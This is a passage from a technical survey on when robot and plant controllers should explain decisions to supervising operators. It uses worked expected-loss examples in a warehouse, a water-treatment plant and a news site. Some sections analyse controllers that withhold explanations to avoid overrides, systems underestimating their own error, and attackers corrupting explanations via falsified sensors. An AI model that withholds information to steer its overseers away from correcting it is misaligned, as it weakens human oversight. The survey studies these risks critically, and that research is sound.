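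Explaining to an operator can also violate the other assumptions. Explaining takes time, and some acts may no longer be available when the operator has finished reading. The captain in Palmer's simulator, for example, could level off at 5,000 feet only until the aircraft passed that height. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that information can lower expected utility when acts change the probabilities of the states. In the warehouse, waiting at the junction would change those probabilities if robot 7 blocked the colleague coming to clear the aisle.

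The theorem can still hold when an explanation is vague. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that makes something more or less likely without establishing it for certain. An explanation such as "aisle 4 is probably blocked" would therefore still be harmless to an ideal operator who could read it without spending any time or effort.

Good's theorem is also about one reasoner who gathers evidence for his or her own decision, whereas here a controller decides what somebody else will see. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz, 2013) deals with a similar arrangement in displays for NASA's Mission Control Center, and introduces separate measures for the expected value of revealed and of displayed information. The person reading the display may reasonably start from different beliefs than the computer. An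 operator who remembers several unnecessary detours last week might put p at 0.2, in which case it would be right to override whenever a rerouting looks wrong. If p is 0.02, as the controller estimates, overriding is a mistake, and the controller will withhold the long explanation to prevent it. Whether withholding it is wise depends on which of them is right about p.

### When the system is confidently wrong

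The main difficulty with this approach is that the system has to estimate the chance of its own error. Suppose the controller estimates p at 0.02 in a situation where reroutings are in fact wrong 30% of the time. It shows nothing, and the expected loss is 18.7, which the long explanation would have halved to 9.4. If the green tick is available, the controller displays it, because at an estimate of 0.02 the calculation slightly favours the tick over showing nothing, and the true expected loss rises to 21.6.

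Overestimating p does less damage than underestimating it, at least with these numbers. If the controller estimates p at 0.30 when it is really 0.02, it gives the long explanation and incurs an expected loss of 4.36 instead of 2.18.

Underestimates are hard to avoid because the system often estimates p from the same information that led to the wrong action. If the laser scanner registers plastic wrapping as a solid object, that reading causes the controller to reroute the robot and also makes it confident in the decision. Twenty seconds of identical readings may increase its confidence further, even though they only repeat the same error.

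According to *Explanations for human-on-the-loop*, an operator can detect problems that the system is unaware of. Such problems do not raise the system's estimate of p, so the rule tends to recommend giving no explanation in the cases where the operator has most to contribute. This undermines one of the reasons for having an operator. People may also be less likely to notice an error when they get no explanation. In an experiment that Garlan reports, people who received no explanation tended to agree with a robot's plan, which he calls bad news when the plan does not match what they want.

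Silence can also mislead operators who learn that the controller explains only doubtful decisions, because they may take it as a sign that everything is fine and check less often. If this lowered a₀ from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold for the short explanation would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. The designer would have to recalculate the policy, and operators might then adjust to the new one. A model in which a₀ is a fixed property of the operator leaves out these changes.

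### Better estimates, worst cases and random explanations

The most direct remedy is to estimate p from something other than the controller's own reasoning. Suppose 4% of reroutings are wrong, and a separate program that checks the camera image flags 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A flag then raises p from 0.04 to about 0.37, which clearly warrants the long explanation, and no flag lowers it to about 0.013. But this works only if the program and the controller make different mistakes. If the program also mistakes plastic wrapping for a solid object, it won't flag those reroutings, and the controller will lower its estimate of p when it should raise it.

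Past records are another independent source, but the controller's silence can make them understate the error rate. Suppose 10% of reroutings are wrong, and the warehouse learns of an error only when an operator overrides the rerouting. If operators override 40% of wrong reroutings when the controller gives no explanation, the recorded error rate is 4%. This is just below the 5% threshold, so the controller remains silent, even though the true rate would warrant the long explanation.

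A designer who distrusts any single estimate of p can use a range of values and choose the explanation with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the warehouse, the expected loss of every option rises with p, so the worst case is the top of the range. If p is between 0.02 and 0.15, the long explanation has an expected loss of at most 6.7, compared with 9.85 for silence. This method protects against a moderate underestimate of p and suits the asymmetry between the two kinds of error.

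The drawback of this protection is that the controller will explain many actions that are right. If operators respond by reading only half of the long explanations, while the robot still waits every time, the guaranteed figure rises from 6.7 to about 9.3, which removes most of the advantage over silence. Someone also has to choose the range. A range that comes from the same faulty sensor model may be too narrow, and a range from 0 to 1 would make the controller give the long explanation every time.

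Information can also be harmful under worst-case reasoning. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines a decision-maker who works with a set of possible probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value. Information can have negative value for this decision-maker if every available policy requires acting on it, but not if they are free to ignore it. Although an operator is formally free to ignore an explanation, in practice they may find it difficult to carry on as before once they have read that the evidence is weak.

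Explaining some actions at random, regardless of p, would sometimes alert the operator to an error that the controller had no reason to suspect, but it is a poor way to reduce losses in the incident at hand. Suppose that among the incidents where the controller estimates p at 0.02, some fraction really have an error rate of 0.30. The long explanation beats silence on average only if that fraction is above 19%. The controller should therefore explain all of these incidents if the fraction is above 19% and none otherwise. Explaining a random selection gives an average result between those of the two options, so it can't beat the better one.

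The better argument for random explanations is that they produce information for later decisions. With the long explanation, operators override 80% of wrong reroutings instead of 40%, so explaining a random sample of incidents would reveal many errors that go unnoticed when the controller gives no explanation. In the example with the misleading records, the measured error rate would rise from 4% to 8%, enough for the controller to start giving explanations. The MDP above does not capture this benefit, because it covers a single incident and treats p as known. A designer would have to add the controller's uncertainty about p to the state and model many incidents, which makes the model much larger, or set the rate of random explanations by judgement.

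Inspecting a random sample of the aisles after the robots have been rerouted would measure p more directly. It would also catch the 20% of errors that operators miss even with the long explanation, and it would not delay any robots at the junction. But inspection works only if the evidence is still there, and an aisle may have been cleared before anyone arrives.

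## Other formal accounts of explaining a plan

The warehouse calculations start from the probabilities that an operator will override, and do not account for why an explanation changes them. Researchers in automated planning have mostly modelled what the listener believes about the task, or what the planner gave up, and used that to compute what an explanation should contain. They have said less about whether explaining is worth the delay.

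### Changing the listener's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the fact that the planner and the listener may have different models of the same task. A model here consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with a cost, the conditions it requires and its effects. The cheapest plan in the planner's model, M_R, can look wasteful or even impossible in the listener's model, M_H. An explanation is a set of changes to M_H that produces an updated model M′. Every change has to agree with M_R, and together they have to bring the plan π closer to looking optimal:

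C(π, M′) − C\*(M′) < C(π, M_H) − C\*(M_H)

C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The explanation is complete if the left side is zero, meaning the listener can find no plan with a lower cost. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, includes the stricter condition in its definition of an explanation.

The 2017 paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Its user expects three steps instead of four, because the user's model lacks three facts:

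1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Telling the user all three facts is a complete explanation, but fact 1 is enough. Once the user knows it, the optimal plan in the user's model also has four steps. Fact 1 alone is the minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the plan look optimal.

It can stop working if the user learns more. A user who knows fact 1 and then discovers fact 2 will expect a separate step for lowering the torso, and the robot's plan will seem to leave it out. Facts 2 and 3 together avoid this problem. The user may then think that lowering the torso without tucking the arm would be enough, but that plan also has four steps, so the robot's plan still counts as optimal. It remains optimal if the user later learns fact 1. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation that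 keeps working as the user learns more minimally monotonic.

To find a minimally complete explanation, their program starts from the listener's model and tries one change, then two, and so on. For each modified model, it has to solve a new planning problem to check whether the plan is now optimal. In tests on stacking blocks, with ten differences between the models, the shortest complete explanations contained only two or three changes. But the search was slow. On one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

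The method also makes the strong assumptions that the planner knows the listener's model and that the listener can find the best plan in it as well as the planner could. The number of changes is a rough measure of cost. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several minimal explanations, and users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. Hybrid systems combine discrete choices with continuous quantities, such as opening a valve and the resulting water level, and no algorithm can find the optimal plan for every such system.

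Unlike the three-part model, model reconciliation excludes useful falsehoods such as "Aisle 4 is closed for cleaning", because every change to the listener's model has to agree with the controller's model. However, this means the controller's model is assumed to be correct. If the controller has wrongly marked aisle 4 as blocked, then "aisle 4 is blocked" is a complete explanation, and an operator who believes it has no reason to override. The method treats every disagreement as the listener's mistake, so it will tend to reduce needed overrides along with mistaken ones. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could instead negotiate, for example to correct the robot's model, but their algorithms do not cover that case.

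### Explaining less by planning differently

A planner can avoid some explanations by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the listener. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. The plan must look optimal after the explanation E, and the planner minimises

|E| + α × [C(π, M_R) − C\*(M_R)]

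where |E| is the number of changes in the explanation, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan compared with the best one, and α is a weight that the designer sets.

In their example, a robot searches a collapsed building while its commander follows from outside with an old map. The route the commander expects is blocked. The robot can use a passage that the collapse opened, which requires three corrections to the map, or clear rubble from a corridor the commander knows about, which takes more work but requires only one correction. With a high α the robot takes the new passage, and with a low α it clears the rubble.

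The paper also gives averages for the routes in a mock search task. The robot's own best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 changes to the listener's model. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one change, and the plans that people expected cost 16 and needed none. If these averages described a single problem, the three totals would be 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The expected plan would then have the lowest total when α is below 0.13, the compromise plan when α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's own plan when α is above 0.5.

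This adds an option that the warehouse model lacks, since its controller can only choose how to explain a detour it has already decided on. But the formula counts only the cost to the robot and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out the effort of interpreting an explanation or checking a plan. That effort was apparent in the mock task, where participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The task's scoring encouraged caution, but the paper also concludes that people are not optimal planners. Someone who cannot see that a plan is optimal may need an explanation that the formula treats as unnecessary.

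### Listeners whose beliefs are uncertain

In practice, a robot rarely knows its listener's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume this knowledge for robots that assist people at close quarters, because users would find it cumbersome to supply a complete model. Its method does not need an explicit model of the user's mind and can also explain disagreements about the state of the world, such as where an object is.

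Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, keep the listener's model but attach probabilities to it, so an explanation only has to make a claim more probable rather than prove it. In one of their examples, the fact a raises the probability of a claim b to 0.88, and the rule "if a, then b" separately raises it to 0.78. An explanation for a particular listener is meant to raise the claim's probability in that listener's model while contradicting as little as possible of what the listener already believes.

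In the warehouse, the claim could be that aisle 5 is the better route. "Aisle 4 is blocked" is a fact that supports it, and "clearing a blocked aisle usually takes longer than driving a detour" is a rule. An experienced operator probably already knows the rule and so learns more from the fact.

Degrees of belief suit a supervising operator better than complete agreement, because the decision to override depends on how sure the operator is. The goal is still one-sided, because such explanations can only reassure the operator, as the green tick does in the warehouse.

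### What the rejected plan would have cost

Sometimes the operator and the system agree on the facts and differ about priorities. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a robot's policy by comparing it with policies that do better on one objective and worse on others. The planner minimises a weighted sum of objectives such as travel time, collisions and intrusion into private rooms:

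C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected amount of objective i that action a adds in state s, and kᵢ is its weight. After finding the best policy, the planner takes each objective in turn. It sets a target θᵢ that is better than the chosen policy's value, reduces the weight of that objective almost to nothing, and solves a new problem:

minimise Σ xₛₐ × C⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a), subject to Σ xₛₐ × Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ θᵢ

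C⁽ⁱ⁾ is the cost with the reduced weight, and xₛₐ is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. Other constraints make these numbers consistent with the probabilities in the MDP and allow only one action per state. Without the one-action rule, the solution might be a policy that picks between corridors at random, which would be awkward to present as an alternative.

Three possible routes show why the choice of target matters. The times and collisions for routes A and C come from an example by Garlan, while route B and the weights are invented.

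| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost at 1 per minute and 10 per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| B | 4.9 | 0.22 | 7.1 |
| C | 4 | 0.40 | 8.0 |

The robot chooses route A. If the planner looks for any route that takes less than 5 minutes, it finds B, which is so similar to A that the user learns almost nothing from the comparison. With a target of 4.2 minutes, it finds C. The robot can then fill in a template to explain that C would save a minute but double the expected collisions from 0.2 to 0.4, and that the saving is not worth the increase. If C took 4.4 minutes, no route would meet the target, so Sukkerd and colleagues let the planner miss the target at a penalty, as long as the alternative still improves on the chosen route.

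A user who reads this explanation can check whether the robot's priorities match their own, and participants in the user study did so more accurately with the explanation than without it. But the method defines only the explanation's content precisely. It doesn't represent what the reader will do next or how long reading takes, and each additional objective can add another alternative to the text.

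The user can also supply the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why not B?" as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner solves the constrained problem and compares the two plans. Garlan describes a similar scheme, using the example of a robot that should wait for somebody to move an obstacle. The warehouse operator who sees a colleague coming to clear aisle 4 could ask "why not wait?", and the answer might show that the controller's plan is based on a much longer wait. With this approach, the operator decides when an explanation is worth the time, which helps only if the operator already suspects that something is wrong.

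Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, analyse how the plan would change across a range of priorities, rather than considering only single alternatives. They run the planner many times with different weights and use standard statistical methods to simplify the results. Principal component analysis and a related method for categorical data show which objectives and choices tend to go together. Clustering groups similar policies, which Garlan's slides label with names such as "the fast" and "the balanced". Decision trees identify the choices that best predict the outcome, such as whether to pass through a certain location.

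A small example in the paper shows why people need this help. The shorter of two routes is 3.4 units long, has one partly blocked section and passes through rooms where people work. The longer is 4 units long and has a fully blocked section, but disturbs nobody. After scaling each objective from 0 to 1, the shorter route scores 0.147 for time, 0.5 for collisions and 0 for privacy, while the longer one scores 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the longer route scores higher overall, 0.33 to 0.22. If time and collisions keep equal weights, the shorter route is preferred only when the weight on privacy falls below about 0.24. Equal weights therefore do not give the objectives equal influence, because the routes differ little in length but greatly in privacy. A designer needs to know this before choosing the weights, and an operator with a robot waiting at a junction has no time to work it out.

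### Explanations as steps in a plan

Li and colleagues' idea of treating an explanation as an action also appears in robotics. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) builds it into model reconciliation. The planner's model pairs each fact about the world with a second fact recording whether the observer believes it. The robot can take a step only if the step is possible and the observer believes it is. Explanatory actions change the observer's model of the robot, so a planner may have to insert one before a step that would otherwise look impossible. Ordinary actions can also inform the observer, as when a robot demonstrates a skill instead of describing it. In the worst case, finding such a plan is no harder than ordinary planning, since both problems belong to the same complexity class.

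This determines the latest point at which an explanation can come, but not whether the observer will have time to absorb it. It also assumes the robot knows everything the observer believes.

*Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024) uses probabilities instead of certainties to represent what kind of explanation a user prefers. The problem is written in RDDL, a language for planning under uncertainty, and the robot can choose to explain as well as to move or carry out tasks. An explanation can be visual or textual, rich or poor in detail, long or short, and local or global in scope. Rewards depend on how well the explanation matches the user's preferences and on whether the robot completes its task. An earlier version by Halilovic and Krivic planned explanations without probabilities.

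In their example, a robot librarian fetches a book, arrives late and explains itself to the visitor. The model gives this visitor a 0.6 probability of preferring text, 0.7 of preferring little detail, 0.8 of preferring a long explanation and 0.9 of preferring a global one. If these preferences are independent, an explanation with all four features has a 0.30 probability of matching all the visitor's preferences. The robot in the sample plan chooses a visual explanation instead, which lowers the probability to 0.20. The model draws the visitor's preferences at random, and the authors accept that the robot will sometimes misjudge them because this seems more realistic to the authors. If a visitor's tastes are stable, always choosing the most likely style would be better.

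For a supervisor, a more serious limitation is that the reward measures satisfaction. An operator may like an explanation that leads to a mistaken override, or dislike one that prevents one. A designer could add the consequences of overrides to the reward function, but would then need the same probabilities as in the warehouse. Halilovic and colleagues say the accuracy of their model depends on its probabilities, which may take a lot of data to tune.

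### When each approach recommends explaining

| Approach | Content | Effect | Cost | When to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | Changes to the listener's model | The plan looks optimal | Number of changes | When the plan looks worse to the listener than it is |
| Contrastive explanation | Gains and losses of alternative plans | None in the model | None in the model | After planning, or when the user asks |
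| Halilovic and colleagues | Form, detail, length and scope | User satisfaction | Whatever the rewards include | When explaining earns the highest expected reward |
| Content, effect and cost | A label for each prepared explanation | Changes in the probability of an override | Delay and attention | When expected utility is higher than under silence |

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* adds a rule that limits explanations to critical states, those in which the choice of action greatly affects how well the robot does. In a small grid example, five squares are critical. The rule depends only on the task, not on whether the listener needs an explanation at those points.

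Model reconciliation and the three-part model can lead to opposite decisions about whether to explain a plan. Suppose the detour surprises the operator, who trusts the controller and will allow the detour anyway. Reconciliation calls for an explanation because the plan does not look optimal to the operator, while the three-part model calls for one only if it would change a decision for the better. Now suppose the operator has read an outdated report that aisle 4 is blocked, and the controller has made the same mistake. The detour looks optimal, so reconciliation calls for no explanation. The three-part model can still call for showing the sensor evidence if the controller's estimate of its own error is high enough, and that evidence might lead the operator to check the camera. This second case matters more for supervision because nobody is surprised and the error goes uncorrected. Surprise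 is a better guide to when to explain if the purpose is to teach people how a system works.

### Deriving the effect from the content

Model reconciliation derives an explanation's effect from its content, but assumes that the listener reasons perfectly. The three-part model allows for an operator who makes mistakes, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities for each explanation separately. The two approaches could be combined by calculating how an explanation changes the operator's beliefs, and then how a fallible operator acts on those beliefs.

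For example, let r be the operator's estimate of the probability that the rerouting is wrong. With the losses from the warehouse, 100 for a wrong detour that stands and 20 for a mistaken override, the expected gain from overriding is

G = 100r − 20(1 − r) = 120r − 20

A perfect reasoner overrides whenever G is positive, which means whenever r is above one sixth. A common way to represent a fallible one is to make the probability of an override rise smoothly with G:

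P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βG))

If β is 0, the operator in effect tosses a coin, and as β grows, the operator approaches perfect reasoning. Suppose β is 0.1 and the operator starts with r = 0.08. Under silence and with no other information, the operator overrides with probability 0.26, whether the rerouting is right or wrong.

Now the controller shows the long explanation. As before, the rerouting then looks wrong 80% of the time when it is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. By Bayes' theorem, r rises to 0.41 if the rerouting looks wrong and falls to 0.02 if it looks right. Putting these values into the formula and averaging gives a needed-override probability of 0.79 and a mistaken-override probability of 0.23. If the controller really is wrong 8% of the time, the expected loss falls from 10.7 to 5.8, not counting the cost of explaining.

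This method has the advantage of predicting effects that nobody has measured. For an operator who remembers last week's unnecessary detours and starts at r = 0.2, the same explanation gives 0.84 and 0.28. A designer could also change the explanation's content, estimate how strongly the new evidence separates right reroutings from wrong ones, and recalculate.

Reconciliation compares the controller's model with the operator's, but whether an override is needed depends on the actual state of the aisle. The combined model would therefore need to go beyond either current approach by representing both the possibility that the controller is wrong and what the operator can see but the controller cannot.

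The formula for fallible choices also needs testing. It treats mistakes as random, but people often make systematic ones. For example, a newcomer may wrongly take a scanner reading as proof of an obstacle, and no value of β describes that error. The designer would have to model the faulty inference or fit the formula separately to groups of operators.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) argues against modelling what the recipient understands, because such a model would be an unverifiable estimate. It reconciles reports about the state of the task instead. This is a serious objection to any system that can be tested only against its own model of the listener. It has less force here because the combined model also predicts how often operators will override, which an observer can count. If the predictions fail, the designer can go back to measured override rates.

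Computing time limits the size of problem the combination can handle. Searching through changes to a complete task model took up to two hours even when the listener's beliefs were known exactly, and uncertainty about those beliefs would multiply the models to consider. A designer could more realistically restrict the calculation to a few facts that matter for the decision, such as whether the aisle is blocked and how long clearing it would take, and to a handful of prewritten explanations.

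## What the model-checking studies found

David Garlan and several co-authors have applied probabilistic models of explanation to an industrial control system, a news website, a robot delivery service and a computer game. These studies represent operators as sets of probabilities. The researchers choose, for example, how likely an operator is to complete a task with and without an explanation, and a program calculates the consequences.

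This kind of calculation can reveal consequences of the assumptions that are hard to see in advance and show which probabilities most affect the decision, but it cannot establish that real operators have those probabilities. The worked examples below simplify the published scenarios and use invented numbers, so they show how such decisions depend on the assumptions but do not predict what any real operator would do.

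### An industrial control system

Adepu and colleagues evaluated the model of content, effect and cost on what they describe as a realistic industrial control system with adaptive behaviours. The case has a longer history, since *Explanations for human-on-the-loop* already cites a June 2020 technical report on explanations for a secure industrial control system. The on-the-loop operator is especially valuable here because an attacker may be falsifying the measurements the system relies on.

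Researchers use SWaT, a scaled-down copy of a water treatment plant, to study attacks on industrial plants. According to *SWaT testbed*, a description of the site by the security company Kaspersky, it has six processes: water intake, chemical disinfection, ultrafiltration, chlorine removal with ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis, and filter membrane cleaning. Programmable controllers, several levels of network and operators' workstations connect them, which gives an attacker many places to interfere.

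Suppose the level sensor in the intake tank of a plant like this shows the tank half full, while the flow meter readings imply it is nearly full. The controller classifies this as an attack that is falsifying the level sensor's readings, and closes the inlet valve in response. If the real cause is a broken flow meter, closing the valve needlessly cuts off water to the rest of the plant, for a loss of 40 unless the operator reopens the valve. If the attack is real and the operator reopens the valve, the tank overflows, for a loss of 200.

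The controller can explain itself by showing both readings and the recent history of the flow. Suppose this raises the probability of a needed override from 0.3 to 0.7, lowers that of a mistaken override from 0.05 to 0.03, and takes up operator time worth 1. Let p be the probability that closing the valve is wrong. The expected losses are then:

Closing the valve silently: 0.7 × 40p + 0.05 × 200(1 − p) = 10 + 18p

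Closing it and then explaining: 0.3 × 40p + 0.03 × 200(1 − p) + 1 = 7 + 6p

Explaining is better at every value of p. But here the controller acts before the operator starts to read, so the explanation delays nothing. If the controller explains first and leaves the valve open in the meantime, the tank may overflow. Let g be the probability that this happens when the attack is real. The expected loss of explaining first is

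1 + 12p + (1 − p) × [200g + 6(1 − g)]

| Probability that closing is wrong | Close silently | Close, then explain | Explain first, g = 0.01 | Explain first, g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| 0.10 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| 0.30 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 15.6 |
| 0.50 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.9 |

Explaining first is still better than silence when the chance of overflow while the operator reads (g) is 1%, but at 5% it is worse unless the controller's uncertainty is very high. At p = 0.1, the two options are equal when g is about 2.4%. A designer of this plant would therefore benefit from measuring how fast the tank fills and how long operators take to read before trying to measure how suspicious they are.

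Better still, the controller can close the valve first and explain afterwards, because an operator can reopen it. For an action that cannot be undone, such as releasing a tank of treated water, the delay has to come before the action if the operator is to have any say.

The type of model also affects the answer. In an MDP, attacks come at random moments. If the tank is nearly full 1% of the time, g is about 0.01, and explaining first looks safe. An attacker who can see the tank level will wait until the tank is nearly full. Then g is close to 1, and at p = 0.1 the expected loss of explaining first is about 182, compared with 11.8 for staying silent. A stochastic game can represent such an attacker as a player, but it overestimates the risk from one who cannot see the tank level.

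An attacker can also corrupt the explanation. Suppose the attacker wants the plant to run dry and falsifies the flow meters, so that the controller closes the valve needlessly. The explanation then shows the operator the false readings as evidence for closing the valve. If this lowers the probability of a needed override to 0.2, below its value under silence, the expected loss of closing and then explaining rises to 7 + 26p, and explaining is worse than silence whenever p is above 0.375. So the benefit of showing evidence depends on whether the attacker controls it, and an explanation for a plant under attack should preferably use a sensor outside the affected network.

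### Opportunity, willingness and capability

The plant's operator only has to decide whether to override. When the system needs a person to carry out a task, the model also has to predict whether the person will do it, and do it well. Cámara and colleagues took their answer from Eskins and Sanders, who proposed a model of people in computer systems in 2011 to analyse security problems whose outcome depends on human behaviour. It divides the conditions for carrying out a task into three:

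- Opportunity is whether circumstances allow the operator to do the task, for instance whether he or she has access to the machine room.
- Willingness is whether an operator who has the opportunity attempts the task. Stress or a heavy workload may reduce it.
- Capability is whether an operator who attempts the task succeeds, which depends on training among other things.

If o, w and k are the corresponding probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the probability of success is

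P(success) = o × w × k

Here k stands for capability, no longer for the operator's knowledge. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the modeller's assumptions are in the three numbers.

Cámara and colleagues built these ideas into Stitch, a language for describing how a system may adapt. A tactic in Stitch has a condition for using it, an action, and a test of whether the action worked. In their network of devices at wind and solar plants, the automatic tactic for starting another computer can run only if one is idle. It then attaches unassigned devices up to the computer's limit, and it succeeds only if no device is left over. Failure signals to the system that it may need another computer.

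A tactic that depends on a person can fail for more reasons than an automatic one. Even when a computer is idle, the operator may be elsewhere, may not start the task or may make a mistake. To compare the two kinds of tactic, the system needs a common measure of success. In this network, the main measure is the number of data requests processed per second, followed by the cost of running the computers. Cámara and colleagues noted that earlier methods could rank automatic adaptations this way but could not represent the many uncertainties of human behaviour.

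### A news website under a possible attack

Li and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to an adaptive news website facing potential denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website with so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot use it. A sudden rise in traffic may be an attack, but it may also come from readers following an important story. If the site blocks those readers, it turns them away when they most want to read it.

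Li and colleagues judge an explanation by its effect on how well the operator can help. Of the three conditions, this mainly concerns capability. An operator who knows why the system wants help may also be more willing to give it. But an explanation doesn't change opportunity, since it can't, for example, give the operator access to a locked room.

Suppose the site can automatically serve simpler pages without pictures, which is worth 22. It can also prompt the operator to connect and configure additional equipment, which is worth 50 if the operator succeeds and nothing otherwise. Explaining the traffic pattern first delays the work, which reduces the value by 5. The table compares three operators, each 80% likely to attempt the task when they can.

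| Operator | Probability of opportunity | Capability without and with explanation | Simpler pages | Ask silently | Ask and explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available, little training | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.8 | 22 | 21.6 | **23.8** |
| Often unavailable, little training | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 | **22** | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Available, well trained | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.95 | 22 | **32.4** | 29.2 |

For the first operator, the explanation affects the quality of the help and also makes asking for it the system's best choice. Without an explanation, the system would do better to leave the operator alone and serve simpler pages. A study that only compared explaining with silence would miss this effect, because the decisions to explain and to involve a person depend on each other. Li and colleagues account for this dependence by having the planner decide when an adaptation strategy should include an explanation.

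The second operator would learn as much from the explanation as the first, but is absent so often that the improvement rarely matters. The third would learn little from the explanation, already knowing most of what it covers.

Because the model multiplies these probabilities, a laboratory study can misstate how much an explanation helps at work. Suppose the explanation also raises the first operator's willingness from 0.8 to 0.95. Improving capability alone adds 0.144 to the probability of success, improving willingness alone adds 0.081, and improving both adds 0.252, more than the sum of the two. In a laboratory, where all the participants are present and attempt the task, an experimenter would see only the 0.2 rise in capability. That figure overstates the gain at work if the explanation affects capability alone, and understates it if the explanation also persuades people to act.

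Li and colleagues used PRISM-games for the news website, so the calculation can include an opponent. If an attacker who notices that the site is waiting can send more traffic and raise the cost of the delay from 5 to 8, asking and explaining is worth 20.8 for the first operator. Serving simpler pages is then the better choice, so a system designed to maximise the result it can guarantee should not explain.

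A worst-case guarantee, however, treats readers of a big story as if they were trying to harm the site. Let h be the probability that the traffic is an attack, and suppose that the delay costs 8 in an attack and 5 otherwise. Its expected cost is then 5 + 3h, and explaining to the first operator is the best choice as long as this is below 6.8, which means h is below 0.6. A designer with a reasonable estimate of h can therefore mix the two methods, using a hostile player to model attacks and ordinary probabilities to model readers. Without such an estimate, the cautious choice is to serve simpler pages, but then the operator is not told about some surges they could have helped with.

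### Preparing people for a task

An operator who has to switch tasks without warning may not understand the new task well enough to do it properly. A notice beforehand can help the operator turn their attention to it. Li, Cámara and colleagues applied their model of these preparatory notices to a scenario where people and robots deliver goods together. Their method calculates when to send a notice and in what form, based on the state of the operator, the system and its environment.

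An early notice need not delay the delivery, unlike an explanation the robot gives while waiting at a junction. Its main drawback is that it interrupts whatever the operator is doing, and more noticeable forms interrupt more.

Suppose a robot will soon need someone to unload it. A quiet message on the operator's screen costs 0.5 and has a 50% chance of being read. A loud alert costs 2 and has a 95% chance. After reading either one, an operator with little training is 30 percentage points more likely to unload the goods correctly, while a well-trained operator is only 10 points more likely.

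| Best choice | Value of the task, little training | Value of the task, well trained |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Below 3.3 | Below 10 |
| Quiet message | 3.3 to 11.1 | 10 to 33.3 |
| Loud alert | Above 11.1 | Above 33.3 |

In this example, the notice helps the trained operator one third as much as the untrained one, so the task has to be three times as valuable to justify the same interruption.

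If the system knows only that the robot has a 0.5 probability of needing help, all the thresholds double, because half the notices turn out to be unnecessary. Waiting can then be worthwhile. Suppose that after two minutes the probability will have become either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. A notice sent then leaves the operator less time to prepare, so it improves the chance of success by 25 percentage points instead of 30. If the system can only send quiet messages to an operator with little training, it should never send one for tasks worth less than 4.4. For tasks worth between 4.4 and 13.3, it should wait and send the message only if help has become likely. For more valuable tasks, it should send the message immediately.

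Unlike in the warehouse, waiting here can bring new information, but it leaves less time to prepare, and the best moment to send a notice depends on both. The example does not account for how repeated notices affect the operator. Someone who has received several warnings about deliveries that needed no help will probably ignore more of them, and a model that assumes a fixed probability of ignoring a notice will then lead the system to send too many.

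### Personality and the length of explanations

In their 2021 paper *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability*, Alharbi, Huang and Garlan tried to account for differences in personality, which are harder to observe than differences in training. They used personality traits to decide how much explanation to give in Grid, a virtual game in which a person and an automated system work together. They reasoned that people may benefit from different amounts and frequencies of explanation.

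A trait can change both how much a person gains from each second of explanation and how many seconds they need, so the best explanation length may not rise or fall steadily as the trait increases.

For example, suppose a trait affects how quickly people learn. A full understanding is worth 60, each second of explanation costs 1, and after x seconds the listener has gained a share 1 − e^(−rx) of that understanding, where r is the listener's speed of learning. The net benefit is

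60 × (1 − e^(−rx)) − x

and it is greatest when x = ln(60r) / r. A slow learner with r = 0.03 should get 19.6 seconds, a faster one with r = 0.045 should get 22.1 seconds, and one with r = 0.1 should get 17.9 seconds. Here the middle listener gets the longest explanation. The slow learner gets a shorter one because additional seconds would achieve too little, and still understands less at the end. A short explanation is therefore no sign that the listener needs little help.

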